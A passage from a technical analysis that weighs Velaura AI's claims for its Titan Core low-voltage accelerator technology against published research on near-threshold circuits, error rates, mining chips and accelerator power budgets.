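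The parallel design took up 3.4 times the area of the original because it needed a second copy, plus wires and circuits to distribute the inputs and collect the results. With these additions, the total capacitance was 2.15 times the original. Each copy ran at half the clock rate and 58 percent of the voltage, so the design used 2.15 × 0.5 × 0.58² ≈ 0.36 times the original power.

Pipelining gave almost the same saving in much less space. The designer splits a long calculation into two shorter stages, as on an assembly line, and puts a register, a small store for intermediate results, between them. Each stage has half as much to do per tick, so it can work more slowly at a lower voltage. Each result takes two ticks, but a new one still comes out on every tick.

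Those designs started at 5 volts, far above the threshold. By 2010 the usual voltage was close to 1.1 volts and had barely changed for several years, so chips had more transistors than their cooling systems could support at once. Dreslinski and colleagues therefore proposed near-threshold operation for everything from sensors to servers. One of their test processors, Phoenix, used 9.8 times less energy near the threshold than at its normal voltage, but ran 9.1 times slower. Phoenix was a tiny chip with a normal clock of about 9 megahertz, so it provided little evidence about high-performance designs.

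Pinckney and colleagues then worked out how far parallel copies could compensate in larger chips. They simulated scientific programs running on up to 64 processor cores, including the overhead of dividing up the work. On a 32-nanometre process, the best design typically used about 12 cores and a quarter of the original energy. For most of the programs, the best voltage was 0.2 to 0.4 volts above the threshold. Energy use could fall nearly sixfold for a perfectly parallel program, but only twofold for one that had to do 15 percent of its work in sequence. Matrix multiplication is close to perfectly parallel.

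The achievable energy saving from lowering voltage shrank by a factor of about 1.8 between the 180-nanometre and 32-nanometre processes, because newer transistors leaked more and started from a lower voltage. The starting voltage matters a lot for Velaura because going from 1.1 to 0.45 volts cuts switching energy by a factor of about six, while starting from 0.75 volts cuts it by a factor of only 2.8. The tenfold savings in the older literature are therefore a poor guide to what an AI accelerator could gain.

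Velaura's route from mining to AI resembles a forecast in *Can Subthreshold and Near-Threshold Circuits Go Mainstream* (2010) that low-voltage circuits would appear first in specialised chips with tight energy budgets and then as components of high-performance chips.

### Measurements on recent processes

The closest independent comparison with Titan Core is in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, by Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026). They designed and laid out a grid of 1,024 multiply-and-add circuits for a 2-nanometre process, then simulated it at four voltages. The simulated grid reached 2.8 gigahertz at 0.9 volts, 2.1 at 0.7, 1.3 at 0.5 and 0.6 at 0.4. The illustrative model, scaled to match at 0.7 volts, gives 2.8, 2.1, 1.2 and 0.6, so it seems to be a reasonable guide down to about 0.4 volts. However, to allow for differences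 between transistors, Maras and colleagues had to reduce the clock speeds at 0.5 and 0.4 volts to 1.0 and 0.4 gigahertz.

The energy savings were smaller than the square law suggests. Operations per watt were 1.5 times as high at 0.5 volts as at 0.7 volts, and twice as high at 0.4 volts, while the square law gives 2 and 3.1 times. Part of the shortfall came from memory buffers that stayed at the higher voltage. At 0.4 volts, the design would need about five copies to match its original 2-gigahertz target, and would only halve the energy.

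An ordinary 2-nanometre design run at a lower voltage falls well short of a fourfold energy saving, which is a good indication of what Velaura has to improve on. This doesn't refute Velaura's claim, because the simulation assumed slow transistors and the design used a standard library of arithmetic circuits, while Velaura sells libraries designed for low voltage.

GPUs already on the market also provide some evidence, because they lower their own voltage when they slow down. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports that a GPU processing prompts for a language model used the least energy at around 0.9 to 1.0 gigahertz, and more at higher or lower clock speeds. The rise at low speeds resembles the effect of leakage. When a job takes longer, the parts of the chip that constantly draw power use more energy. The potential gain may also be shrinking. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in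 Modern GPUs* (2026) found that NVIDIA's newer H100 and H200 had narrower efficient ranges than its older A40 and A100.

Slowing a GPU down is a poor test of near-threshold operation, though, because its voltage soon stops falling. Liu and colleagues found that the voltage of recent NVIDIA GPUs was nearly flat at low clocks and climbed steeply only near the top speed. *GreenLLM* instead uses the common approximation that voltage rises in line with the clock, which would make power rise with the cube of the clock. An older power model that assumes a straight line was wrong by an average of 7 percent on the B200 and 36 percent on a version of the H100. To reach much lower voltages at a useful speed, a company probably has to design the circuits for them from the start, which supports the case for a product like Titan Core.

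Liu and colleagues also show why lower energy can mean higher speed. A B200 doing large matrix multiplications reaches its power limit of about 1,000 watts and slows its clock to avoid exceeding it. The time a job takes is then roughly its energy divided by the power limit. They rewrote the software to move less data, which cut the energy of one multiplication by 5.6 percent. It finished 5.2 percent sooner, even though it needed slightly more clock cycles. An operator could likewise run a low-voltage chip at the same power and get more work done.

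### How much silicon the same speed needs

Velaura says that Titan Core keeps performance the same, and GamesBeat lists a "potential silicon area reduction depending on the design targets" among its benefits. These claims are hard to reconcile with the use of parallel copies, which take more space. Assuming arithmetic circuits occupy a fifth of a chip, having two copies would make the chip 20 percent larger, and having five would make it 80 percent larger. The largest accelerators already use pieces of silicon close to the maximum size that standard chip-making equipment can print, so they may not have room for extra copies.

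Extra copies would also normally require the customer to change its RTL, but Velaura leaves the logic unchanged. It must therefore recover much of the lost speed in other ways, and several are possible.

Chip factories usually offer transistors with different threshold voltages on the same process. In the illustrative model, a circuit with a threshold of 0.3 volts runs on a 0.75-volt supply. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 volts lets it run at 89 percent of its original speed on 0.5 volts, or 59 percent on 0.375 volts, without duplicating the circuit. However, lowering the threshold this much typically increases leakage more than tenfold. If leakage was 2 percent of the original energy and the leakage current rises exactly tenfold, total energy use falls by a factor of only 1.7 at 0.5 volts and 2.4 at 0.375 volts.

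**Cells designed for low voltage.** Some cells slow down much more than others near the threshold voltage, so design software chooses poorly when it relies on their speeds at normal voltage. *Selecting the Optimal Energy Point in Near-Threshold Computing* reports that circuits ran 35 percent faster near the threshold when the software had accurate low-voltage data. Velaura addresses this problem with custom libraries and design software, which Gupta says are how it maintains frequency. The company could also redesign the cells, which might bring a larger gain.

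In the 1990s example, pipelining, which divides a circuit into shorter stages, recovered a factor of two in speed for 30 percent more area. A modern multiplier already has several stages, so dividing it further would probably gain less, and each new register would use energy. It would also change the number of clock cycles needed to produce a result, which the customer would have to accept.

What counts as the "same performance" depends on the clock speed used for comparison. Liu and colleagues measured a B200 running at about 1.4 gigahertz during a brief initial burst, when it was 13 to 21 percent faster than in steady use. That implies a steady clock of roughly 1.2 gigahertz, which a low-voltage circuit could match more easily than the burst speed.

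A lower clock speed could also explain the smaller area. To reach high speeds, designers use larger transistors and put repeaters (small amplifiers) along the wires. A slower circuit can use smaller transistors. Pinckney and colleagues point out that it also needs fewer repeaters near the threshold, because the transistors slow down much more than the wires do. These changes would also reduce the capacitance, so the energy would fall by more than the square law gives.

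Maras and colleagues recovered the speed in another way. They ran their array at 2 gigahertz and 0.5 volts, where the highest 13 of the 24 bits in each running total became unreliable, and had the hardware ignore those bits. Power fell from 254 to 120 milliwatts at the original speed, and cell area grew by only 1.7 percent. But they had to retrain the AI models to keep the totals small, and most models still needed slower settings for some layers. Gupta says that customers don't have to retrain their models for Titan Core, so Velaura can't be relying on this method.

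A roughly twofold power saving at the same speed, with little or no extra area, looks plausible if Velaura combines several of these changes. A fourfold saving at the same speed in a smaller area would be much more surprising. The phrase "depending on the design targets" more likely means that customers can choose a smaller circuit or a larger power saving, but can't maximize both. That would explain why Velaura asks customers for their priorities at the start. Velaura would have to publish the voltage, clock speed, area and power of the same arithmetic block before and after its redesign to show otherwise.

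## Why low voltage is difficult and what the mining chips show

Lowering a circuit's voltage can make it give wrong answers as well as slow it down. At normal voltage, designers leave enough spare time and electric charge for almost every operation to come out right, and lowering the voltage reduces both. Gupta acknowledges this in Velaura's March article, which names the main obstacles as slower circuits, errors caused by particles, unsuitable design software and lower manufacturing yield. Velaura cites its 30 million mining chips as evidence that it has overcome these obstacles, but wrong answers matter much less in Bitcoin mining than in AI.

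### Slow transistors and missed deadlines

Tiny differences in shape and material give the transistors on a chip slightly different threshold voltages. These differences hardly matter when the supply voltage is far above the threshold, but they matter a lot when it is close. The table uses the same illustrative transistor as before, with a threshold of 0.3 volts, and shows how much speed it loses when the threshold is 30 millivolts too high, when the supply is 30 millivolts too low, and when both happen together.

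| Supply voltage | Threshold 30 mV too high | Supply 30 mV too low | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 volts | 9% slower | 5% slower | 14% slower |
| 0.50 volts | 19% slower | 14% slower | 33% slower |
| 0.40 volts | 37% slower | 32% slower | 67% slower |

Inside a chip, signals travel through chains of gates from one register to the next, and the clock gives every chain the same amount of time. If a signal arrives late, the register stores the wrong value. The calculation then continues with that value, without crashing and usually without reporting a fault.

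The slowest chain therefore limits the whole circuit. If the delays of a million chains have a standard deviation of 5 percent of the average, the slowest will take about 24 percent longer than average. Longer chains have less relative variation because their fast and slow gates partly cancel out. A chain of 16 gates, for example, has half the relative variation of a chain of four. A drawback of pipelining is that it increases this variation by cutting long chains into short ones.

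The simplest remedy is to slow the clock, as Maras and colleagues did in their simulated 2-nanometre array. Larger transistors vary less but take up more space and use more energy.

Velaura's cell libraries and design software should reduce how much speed a designer has to give up. Design software estimates the delay of a chain by adding up the delays of its cells. If the software has only rough data on how each cell varies at low voltage, its estimate has to allow for many cells being slow at once, and the designer gives up speed to guard against a combination that almost never occurs. GamesBeat reports that Velaura spent four years working with TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, on its libraries and software. That work probably included measuring real cells at low voltage, which would be hard for an outsider to reproduce.

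Mining machines can also be tuned chip by chip after manufacture. D-Central, which sells mining equipment, explains that a chip running too fast starts to return bad results, so good firmware searches for the highest clock speed each chip can sustain. Auradine's firmware lets miners change the voltage and frequency while a machine is running, according to Hashrate Index's *Auradine’s Teraflux Bitcoin Mining Systems*. A miner loses little if one chip runs 10 percent slower than its neighbour, but AI accelerators often share one large calculation and have to wait for the slowest. An operator would therefore want to raise the voltage of the slow chips, which reduces the energy saving.

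A circuit can also detect its own late signals. The best-known method is Razor, listed as a 2003 conference paper in a University of Michigan (2024) publication list. A second storage element samples the same signal slightly later than the first. If the two values differ, the signal was late, and the circuit uses the later value or repeats the step. The designer can then lower the voltage until errors occur, but only rarely. The extra storage and repeated steps use energy, so Razor saves energy overall only if errors stay rare.

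### Dips in the supply voltage

The voltage that reaches a transistor is a little lower than the voltage at the edge of the chip, because the wires in between have resistance. It dips further when a large block of circuits starts working simultaneously and draws a surge of current. As the table shows, a 30-millivolt dip reduces speed by 5 percent at 0.75 volts and by 32 percent at 0.4 volts.

A redesigned chip would lose less voltage in its wires. Power is voltage times current, so a circuit that uses a quarter of the power at half the voltage draws half the current, which halves the voltage lost in the same wires. At 0.375 volts, the 30-millivolt dip shrinks to 15 millivolts. That would still slow the illustrative circuit by 22 percent, because the margin above the threshold has shrunk from 450 millivolts to 75.

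Designers can put voltage regulators on the chip, close to the circuits they supply, and let the clock slow briefly when the voltage dips. eeNews Europe's *On chip voltage regulator IP for chiplets and SoCs* reports a 15 percent energy saving from combining the two. But regulators waste some energy, and Velaura has not said whether Titan Core needs them.

Mining is an easy test of this problem because a mining chip does the same work every clock cycle for months, so its current is steady. An accelerator alternates between heavy multiplication and waiting for data, sometimes many thousands of times a second, and each restart can cause a voltage dip.

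### Memory cells that lose their contents

Most memory on a processor chip is SRAM, which usually stores each bit in six transistors. Four form a loop of two gates that keep each other in their current state, and the other two connect the loop to the wires used for reading and writing. Reading must not disturb the loop, but writing must be strong enough to flip it. At low voltage, variation among transistors can cause a cell to flip when it is read or fail to change when it is written.

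These transistors are among the smallest on the chip, so they vary the most. A 100-megabyte memory has 800 million cells, so if one cell in a million fails, it has 800 bad bits.

Memory cells with eight or ten transistors can separate reading from writing and so work at lower voltages, but they are larger. The usual alternative is to keep the memory at a higher voltage. Gupta told GamesBeat that some parts of a Titan Core chip would sit on a different "voltage island", an area with its own supply. Signals between islands must pass through converters, which add some delay and use some energy.

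Intel did the same with Claremont, an experimental PC processor on a 32-nanometre process that it presented in 2012. Its logic worked from 1.2 volts down to 0.28 volts, with the clock falling from 915 megahertz to 3 megahertz, but its memory stayed at 0.55 volts or above. Claremont was most efficient at 0.45 volts and 60 megahertz, where it executed 4.7 times as many instructions per watt as at full voltage. Intel had shown that a complete, conventional processor could run near the threshold, but a chip 15 times slower than normal was of little use in a PC, and Intel never sold it.

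A mining chip avoids most of this difficulty because it stores very little data. Its hashing circuit keeps working values in registers and discards them when the hash is finished.

### Bit flips caused by particles

Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons that reach the ground, and traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit alpha particles. Either particle can release enough charge in the chip to flip a stored bit. Engineers call this a soft error because it does no permanent damage.

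A bit held on one femtofarad of capacitance at 0.75 volts is stored as about 4,700 electrons. Halving the voltage to 0.375 leaves about 2,300, so a weaker hit can flip the bit. Gupta says Velaura counters this at 0.3 to 0.5 volts with "proprietary hardened logic and design-level error correction", but doesn't describe either.

Published designs indicate that hardening usually increases a circuit's area and power use. Sugitani, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) built two hardened versions of a flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit in a register, on a 65-nanometre process and exposed them to alpha particles and neutrons. One had 25 percent fewer errors than a standard flip-flop and used 5 percent more area and 10 percent more power. The other halved the errors but used 42 percent more area and 22 percent more power.

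A stronger method is to store each bit three times and take a majority vote. Gorbunov, Caglar and colleagues (2025), in *Radiation Hardening by Design Concepts for 7-nm FinFET Technologies*, point out that on newer processes the charge from one particle hit can spread beyond a single cell, so the three copies have to sit far enough apart that one hit can't flip two of them. Tripling every register in a matrix circuit would probably use up much of the power that low voltage saves. Velaura has presumably found a method that uses less power, or hardens only the registers where an error would do the most harm.

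Error correction in memory requires much less overhead. Eight check bits for every 64 bits of data are enough to repair any single flipped bit. But they protect only stored data, so they can't show whether a multiplier produced the right number.

In 1984, Huang and Abraham proposed using totals to check matrix multiplication. In the earlier shopping example, two households would pay $7.00 and $6.00 at the first shop. Their combined shopping, three loaves and seven litres, would cost $13.00 there. If the separate bills don't add up to $13.00, at least one of the results is wrong. In a table with thousands of rows, one extra row of totals adds well under 1 percent to the work. But AI hardware usually rounds its numbers, so the totals match only approximately and the check can miss small errors. The check also needs extra logic or a change to the software, while Velaura says it keeps the customer's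 logic the same and needs no new software. "Design-level error correction" could mean a check of this kind, something like Razor, or ordinary memory protection.

### Loss of yield

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work well enough to sell. Variation lowers yield because a chip that works at 0.75 volts may have a few circuits that fail at 0.4 volts.

The effect grows quickly with the size of the chip. If 99 percent of small chips pass their tests, a chip with 50 times the area and no spare parts would pass only 60 percent of the time, since each of the 50 portions has to work. If 95 percent of the small chips pass, only 8 percent of the large ones would. Mining machines spread their work over many small chips. *Approximate Bitcoin Mining* (Vilim, Duwe and Kumar, 2016) bases its calculations on the Bitmain BM1385, a commercial mining chip that drew 10.2 watts, about a hundredth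 of the power of a large accelerator.

Accelerator companies build spare circuits into their chips. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 144 processing blocks, and the main version ships with 132 switched on, so a few bad blocks don't ruin the chip. Velaura's customers could do the same with low-voltage matrix circuits, though the spares would take up some chip area.

Yield also depends on how strict the tests are. Rajendiran (2025) explains in *Cut Defects, Not Yield* that strict limits reject chips that would have worked, while loose limits let through chips that silently corrupt data. A mining company can choose loose limits because a chip that gets 1 percent of its hashes wrong is worth only about 1 percent less, but nobody would knowingly buy an accelerator with that error rate. The same silicon could therefore have a high yield as a miner and a low one as an accelerator. Velaura AI claims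 "world-class manufacturing yield and reliability" in its August release, but does not give a percentage or describe the test the chips had to pass.

### What the patents disclose

Velaura AI's *Titan Core™* product page describes the technology and its cell libraries as patented. A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, so patents on the libraries or the hardened logic would be a good source on how they work.

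Patent Leaderboard lists Auradine patents under four of the company's inventors, mostly on subjects other than low-voltage operation. The *David Carlson* page lists three from 2025, on overclocking for digital-currency mining, controlling and powering several chips, and managing multi-phase clock signals. The *Barun Kar* page adds patents on independent power control for chips and on proxy servers for language models. The *Larry Yu* page lists patents on cooling, and the *Saptadeep Pal* page lists patents on hardware for zero-knowledge proofs. None of the titles mentions low-voltage cells, hardened logic or error correction. The clock patent could be relevant, since staggered clock signals can stop circuits from all drawing current at the same instant.

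A later patent shows how simple a mining machine's communications are. *Controlling and powering multiple chips* (Ilislamoo, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a board on which many chips compute hashes in parallel. Each chip transmits only when it finds a result, without waiting for a request, and one small circuit merges all the chips' outputs into a single signal. Resistors limit the current if one chip short-circuits, so that the fault doesn't shut down the power supply. This design suits a miner, but an accelerator could not communicate this way because it has to exchange large amounts of data constantly.

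Velaura may well have other patents. Applications in the United States normally stay secret for 18 months, and the company could have licensed patents or filed under other inventors' names. It could also be keeping the most valuable parts as trade secrets, which is common for cell libraries. Either way, the word "patented" doesn't yet give outsiders a way to check the claims about errors.

### Why a miner can be wrong so often

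When a mining chip makes a mistake, the result is almost always a hash that misses the target, like nearly every correct hash, and the chip throws it away. Very occasionally the wrong hash appears to win. The machine or the rest of the Bitcoin network can recompute that one hash and reject it at negligible cost. The more expensive error is the opposite one, in which a chip overlooks a winning number, and even that only lowers the miner's income slightly. Vilim and colleagues write the useful hash rate as:

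useful hash rate = (1 − E) × H

H is the number of hashes per second and E is the fraction that are wrong. A chip that gets 2 percent of its hashes wrong earns 2 percent less.

They then proposed making errors on purpose. In simulations of a 65-nanometre design, they replaced the adders with simpler ones that occasionally fail to carry a digit far enough, and the estimated profit rose by 15 percent. Running the circuit faster than its safe limit brought the total gain to about 30 percent. A company that designs mining chips therefore has a commercial reason to accept some errors.

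The additions still have to be fairly reliable, because one wrong digit ruins the hash. Each attempt applies the hash function twice, and Vilim and colleagues count 192 additions that are prone to this error in each application. No more than about one addition in 10,000 can be wrong if errors are to stay below 2 percent per application. At that rate, the miner loses just under 4 percent of its hashes over both applications.

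At that error rate, a machine as fast as Auradine's AH3880, which computes 600 trillion hashes a second, would make about 23 trillion wrong additions every second and still earn 96 percent of its maximum income. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 100 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word or part of a word. If one in 10,000 of those operations were wrong, the model would make about 10 million errors each time.

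The number of chips shipped doesn't show whether Auradine's chips were that unreliable or nearly perfect, because customers would have been reasonably happy with either. MillionMiner, a retailer, even advertises that the AH3880 keeps working when individual chips fail.

Velaura should know the real error rate. A wrong hash looks random, so it appears to win exactly as often as a correct one, and the fraction of reported wins that are false directly measures E. If the chips report every hash that beats an easy target, say one in 4.3 billion, an AH3880 would produce about 140,000 checkable answers a second. The firmware could then measure the whole machine's error rate almost immediately, at any voltage and temperature. Auradine's *Teraflux™ AT2880 Data Sheet* (2024) says the owner's dashboard showed the frequency, voltage and temperature of every circuit board. Velaura probably has one of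 the largest collections of data on how modern low-voltage circuits fail, and publishing even a summary would strengthen its case considerably.

### What carries over to AI chips

Hashing circuits and matrix circuits use similar arithmetic. Hashing circuits spend much of their time adding, and Vilim and colleagues' design uses carry-save adders, which add several numbers without carrying digits between columns, followed by an ordinary adder that does the carrying at the end. Multipliers are commonly built the same way, because multiplying two numbers means adding many partial results. A low-voltage adder cell that works in a miner is therefore a good starting point for a matrix circuit.

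Both kinds of chip also repeat one small block thousands of times, so it is worth optimising that block by hand. Triple-1, a Japanese company, did this for a 3-nanometre mining chip, according to *Crypto Mining ASIC Goes Deep Sub-Threshold on 3 nm* (2025). It designed custom cells and routed the wires manually to run the chip below the threshold voltage, and reported 10.45 joules per trillion hashes. Triple-1 also plans to make AI chips, so Velaura isn't the only company that thinks the skills transfer.

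Velaura's experience with factories should also transfer to AI chips. Its mining chips ran below 0.3 volts, where variation is worse than at the voltages it probably uses for AI. An accelerator company starting from scratch would have to design cells for those conditions, have TSMC make them and compare the results with the software's predictions, which is slow and expensive. The 30 million chips are strong evidence that Velaura has done this successfully.

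Some mining cells may not be suitable for accelerators, though. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, holds a patent on a dynamic latch, according to StorageNewsletter's *BitMain Assigned Patent*. This small, efficient circuit holds a bit as electric charge without a loop to maintain it, so the charge leaks away if the clock stops for too long. That doesn't matter in miners, which run continuously, but accelerators routinely stop the clock in idle circuits to save power. If Velaura's mining libraries rely on similar latches, it will have needed to replace them for Titan Core.

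Ambiq, a Texas company, has sold well over 100 million low-voltage chips, mostly for watches and other small battery-powered devices. Those chips have to give correct answers, so low-voltage chips can be both mass-produced and reliable. But Ambiq's processors run at no more than a few hundred megahertz and use tiny amounts of power. An accelerator has to be as reliable while running several times faster on a much larger piece of silicon, and neither Ambiq nor Velaura has publicly shown that combination.

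### How many errors an AI model can absorb

Neural networks don't need exact arithmetic. Companies already run many language models with numbers rounded to eight or even four bits, and the models lose little accuracy. A network combines thousands of values at each step, so small errors tend to cancel out.

Missed timing produces a different kind of error. In an ordinary adder, carries travel from the lowest bit to the highest, so the highest bits arrive last and are the most likely to be wrong. An error in the lowest bit of a 24-bit running total changes it by 1, while an error in the highest bit changes it by more than 8 million. Without the retraining that Maras and colleagues relied on, Titan Core has to keep those high bits correct.

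In 2020, Behzad Salami and colleagues ran five image-recognition networks on three copies of a Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange, and gradually lowered the voltage. Operations per watt rose by a factor of 2.6 before any accuracy was lost, because the manufacturer had left a large safety margin. Lowering the voltage further improved efficiency by another 43 percent, but the networks became less accurate. Slowing the clock enough to prevent this reduced the extra gain to 25 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing the safety margin rather than from tolerating errors. Accelerators that already adjust their voltage closely have a smaller margin to remove.

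In *Understanding Timing Error Characteristics From Overclocked Systolic Multiply-Accumulate Arrays in FPGAs*, Chamberlin kept the voltage fixed and sped up the clock of the multiply-and-add circuits until they produced timing errors. The rest of the system kept its normal clock, so the processor could record the errors reliably. A chip customer could test Titan Core in much the same way to find out how close it runs to failure.

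Errors matter more in training, when a model learns through many small changes to its parameters. During ordinary use, a wrong value spoils at most one answer or conversation, unless it lands in a stored parameter. In training, it can enter an update that every accelerator in the cluster applies, and all later steps build on the result. Jeffrey Ma and colleagues studied this in 2025 by training language models on machines known to corrupt data. The errors were mostly small at each step, but some models drifted towards different parameters from those trained on healthy machines, and a few runs had sudden jumps in error on the training data.

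Silent errors already disrupt training at normal voltage. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. That count includes only the cases Meta noticed. The owner of a single chip would probably never notice one harmful error a year, but at that rate a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have one about every five minutes.

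Velaura's customers could start with chips that only run finished models, where occasional errors do less damage. They could also test the error rate quite quickly. If 1,000 chips run checkable matrix multiplications for 11 days (about 30 chip-years) without an error, customers can say with 95 percent confidence that each chip makes, on average, fewer than one error every ten years. A cluster of 100,000 chips at that limit could still have about 27 errors a day, so a company planning a long training run would want a much larger test, or hardware that catches errors as they happen.

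## How much of a whole chip's power can be saved

Low-voltage arithmetic circuits can reduce only the power that arithmetic uses, however reliable they are. Gupta estimates that arithmetic uses 40 to 70 percent of an accelerator's power. Independent measurements and models suggest that this is about right for training a model or reading a long prompt, but far too high for writing an answer to a single user.

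### Where the power goes

The 1,000-watt chip in Velaura's examples is realistic. NVIDIA's B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, and up to 1,200 in some liquid-cooled systems, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Part of that power goes to the multiply-and-add circuits, and much of the rest goes to moving numbers to them. The numbers start in external memory, which on most large accelerators is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. They move to a large shared cache on the processor, then to smaller memories near the arithmetic circuits, and finally to the registers. Each step charges and discharges wires, and longer wires take more energy. *TESSERA* (2026), a simulator for AI processors, assumes that moving a byte takes 1 to 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at the registers, about 5 at the on-chip memory and 40 to 200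 at the external memory.

A chip also uses power to exchange data with other chips when many accelerators work on one model. Its clock signal switches on every tick throughout the active circuits, even when they have no useful work to do. Control logic uses power to fetch instructions and assign work to circuits. Every transistor connected to the supply also leaks current.

Gupta divides a chip's power into two parts: arithmetic, and memory and data movement. Arithmetic includes the circuits that keep running totals and apply simple functions to the results. He has no separate category for clocks, leakage or control. The 40 to 70 percent probably includes the clocks and leakage inside the arithmetic blocks, since lowering the voltage there would reduce those too, but it is unclear where he counted the rest.

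### Testing the 40 to 70 percent

The best recent evidence for a high share comes from Liu and colleagues, who modelled the energy of a large 8-bit matrix multiplication on a B200 running at 1,000 watts. Their model predicts measured energy with an average error of 0.7 percent. It attributes 17.9 percent of the energy to moving data:

- 8.0 percent to reading the shared cache
- 3.8 percent to reading external memory
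- 3.1 percent to transfers between the chip's two pieces of silicon
- 3.0 percent to receiving the data at the processing blocks.

The other 82 percent covers arithmetic, other instructions and the constant background power of the board. Liu and colleagues don't publish a split, but data from another GPU allows a rough estimate. *AMMA* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts the static power of NVIDIA's older H100 at 125 watts out of about 700, or 18 percent. If background power takes the same share of a B200, about 64 percent is left for arithmetic and the instructions that control it. That is near the top of Gupta's range, for a task that suits the arithmetic circuits unusually well.

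*ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) gives reasons to expect smaller savings. It simulated several generations of accelerator modelled on Google's TPUs, running language models, image generators and recommendation systems. Static power, which a component draws whether or not it is working, accounted for 30 to 72 percent of the energy these chips used while busy. The matrix and vector circuits, which do the arithmetic, drew at most a fifth of that static power because they take up a small part of the silicon (matrix circuits cover about 11 percent of one TPU).

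These figures set an upper limit on arithmetic's share of the energy. If arithmetic used all the energy that isn't static, plus its circuits' full fifth of the static energy, it would take 76 percent of the total in the least leaky case and 42 percent in the leakiest. The real shares must be lower because memory and links also use switching energy. Gupta's 70 percent would be hard to reach on such a chip, and even 40 percent would be hard to reach for some workloads.

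Xue and Huang estimated power from each component's area and manufacturing process, so their results are less certain than measurements. They were also proposing a way to switch off idle circuits, which saves more power if static power is high. But both approaches suggest that Gupta's range applies to a chip whose arithmetic circuits are busy most of the time.

### Training, reading and writing

Whether they are busy depends mainly on how often the chip can reuse a number after fetching it. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens (words or parts of words) together, so the chip fetches each of the model's parameters once and uses it for thousands of tokens. Training works similarly. When the model writes an answer, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the parameters again for every token.

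Xue and Huang found that the matrix circuits were busy most of the time during training and prompt reading, but little used during text generation. External memory showed the opposite pattern, and was idle 64 to 99 percent of the time in the workloads dominated by arithmetic.

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates the energy used by external memory from the number of bits fetched and the energy per bit. If fetching a bit takes 12 picojoules, which is within the range assumed in *TESSERA*, fetching a 16-bit parameter takes 192 picojoules. If a 16-bit operation takes 0.5 picojoules, using that parameter for one token takes 1 picojoule, because it requires one multiplication and one addition. Arithmetic therefore uses as much energy as fetching only when about 190 tokens share each fetch.

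Operators can arrange this sharing by answering many users at once, which engineers call batching. The table uses the same assumed energies to give arithmetic's share of the energy for arithmetic and external memory together, leaving out everything else on the chip:

| Tokens sharing each fetch | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit storage, 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one user, generating) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2% |
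| 16 | 8% | 4% | 25% |
| 64 | 25% | 14% | 57% |
| 256 | 57% | 40% | 84% |
| 4,096 (reading a long prompt) | 96% | 91% | 99% |

The last two columns show that smaller number formats can raise or lower the share. An 8-bit parameter takes half as much energy to fetch as a 16-bit one. The energy of multiplication can fall by more than half, because a multiplier has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the digits quarters the work. The 8-bit column assumes that the energy per operation also falls to a quarter. This is probably too optimistic, since the running totals keep more digits than the numbers being multiplied. If the energy per operation only halved, the shares would be the same as for 16 bits.

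Many operators instead store the parameters in four bits and convert them back to 16 bits before multiplying. Fetching the parameters then takes a quarter as much energy, but the arithmetic takes as much as before, so it makes up a larger share of the total. Low-voltage circuits would be more valuable on a chip used this way than on one that does its arithmetic in four or eight bits.

*FCDC* (2026) reports measurements of the 4-bit method on NVIDIA's older A40 GPU, generating text for one user with a 7-billion-parameter model. The GPU drew about 250 to 269 watts with 16-bit parameters and 168 to 178 with 4-bit ones. Arithmetic used very little energy in both tests, so most of the drop must have come from moving fewer bits. The board drew about 70 watts when idle, roughly 40 percent of its power in the 4-bit test. Calculations like the one in the table leave this out. For the attention step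 during prompt reading, *FCDC* found that the A40 used 20 to 1,800 times the energy estimated from arithmetic and external memory alone. The table is therefore useful for comparing workloads, but the shares of a whole chip's power are lower than it shows.

Attention, the step in which a model uses the earlier tokens of a conversation, is a particularly bad case for Titan Core. Each user's conversation is different, so users in a batch can't share this data. In Yu and colleagues' example, the chip does 32 operations for each byte it fetches, which corresponds to the 16-token row of the table with 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip can do 795 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so about 96 percent of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

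Yu and colleagues ran this step on an H100 for one user with a long conversation. The chip drew an average of 693 watts, almost its 700-watt limit, even though its arithmetic circuits were only 5 percent utilized. Besides the 125 watts of static power, they attributed less than 200 watts to external memory and about 370 to the on-chip network, the cache and the control logic. The cache alone used 130 watts, although for long conversations it held the required data less than 1 percent of the time.

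By these figures, arithmetic uses almost none of the chip's power. NVIDIA advertises a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, which would take about 495 watts at the assumed 0.5 picojoules per operation. Five percent of that is 25 watts. Reducing those 25 watts to a quarter would save about 19 watts, or 3 percent of the chip's power.

Yu and colleagues chose a case that GPUs handle badly, because they are proposing a different kind of chip for it. Part of their breakdown also comes from a model. For a cloud company serving hundreds of users with short conversations, arithmetic's share would be much higher. Still, much of the interest in Titan Core is about generating tokens, where the saving is least certain. In his statement for the March launch, Patel of SemiAnalysis credited it with "reducing the energy needed to generate AI tokens".

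Cloud companies could partly avoid this problem by putting Titan Core only in chips that train models or process prompts. Yu and colleagues describe serving systems that already send different steps of a model's work to different hardware. But limiting Titan Core to those chips would shrink the market for Velaura's licences.

### From arithmetic to the whole chip

The saving for a whole chip follows from two numbers. Let *s* be arithmetic's share of the chip's power and *k* the factor by which Titan Core reduces it. Arithmetic used to take *s* and now takes *s*/*k*, while the rest of the chip uses the same as before. The fraction of the chip's power saved is therefore:

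*s* − *s*/*k* = *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

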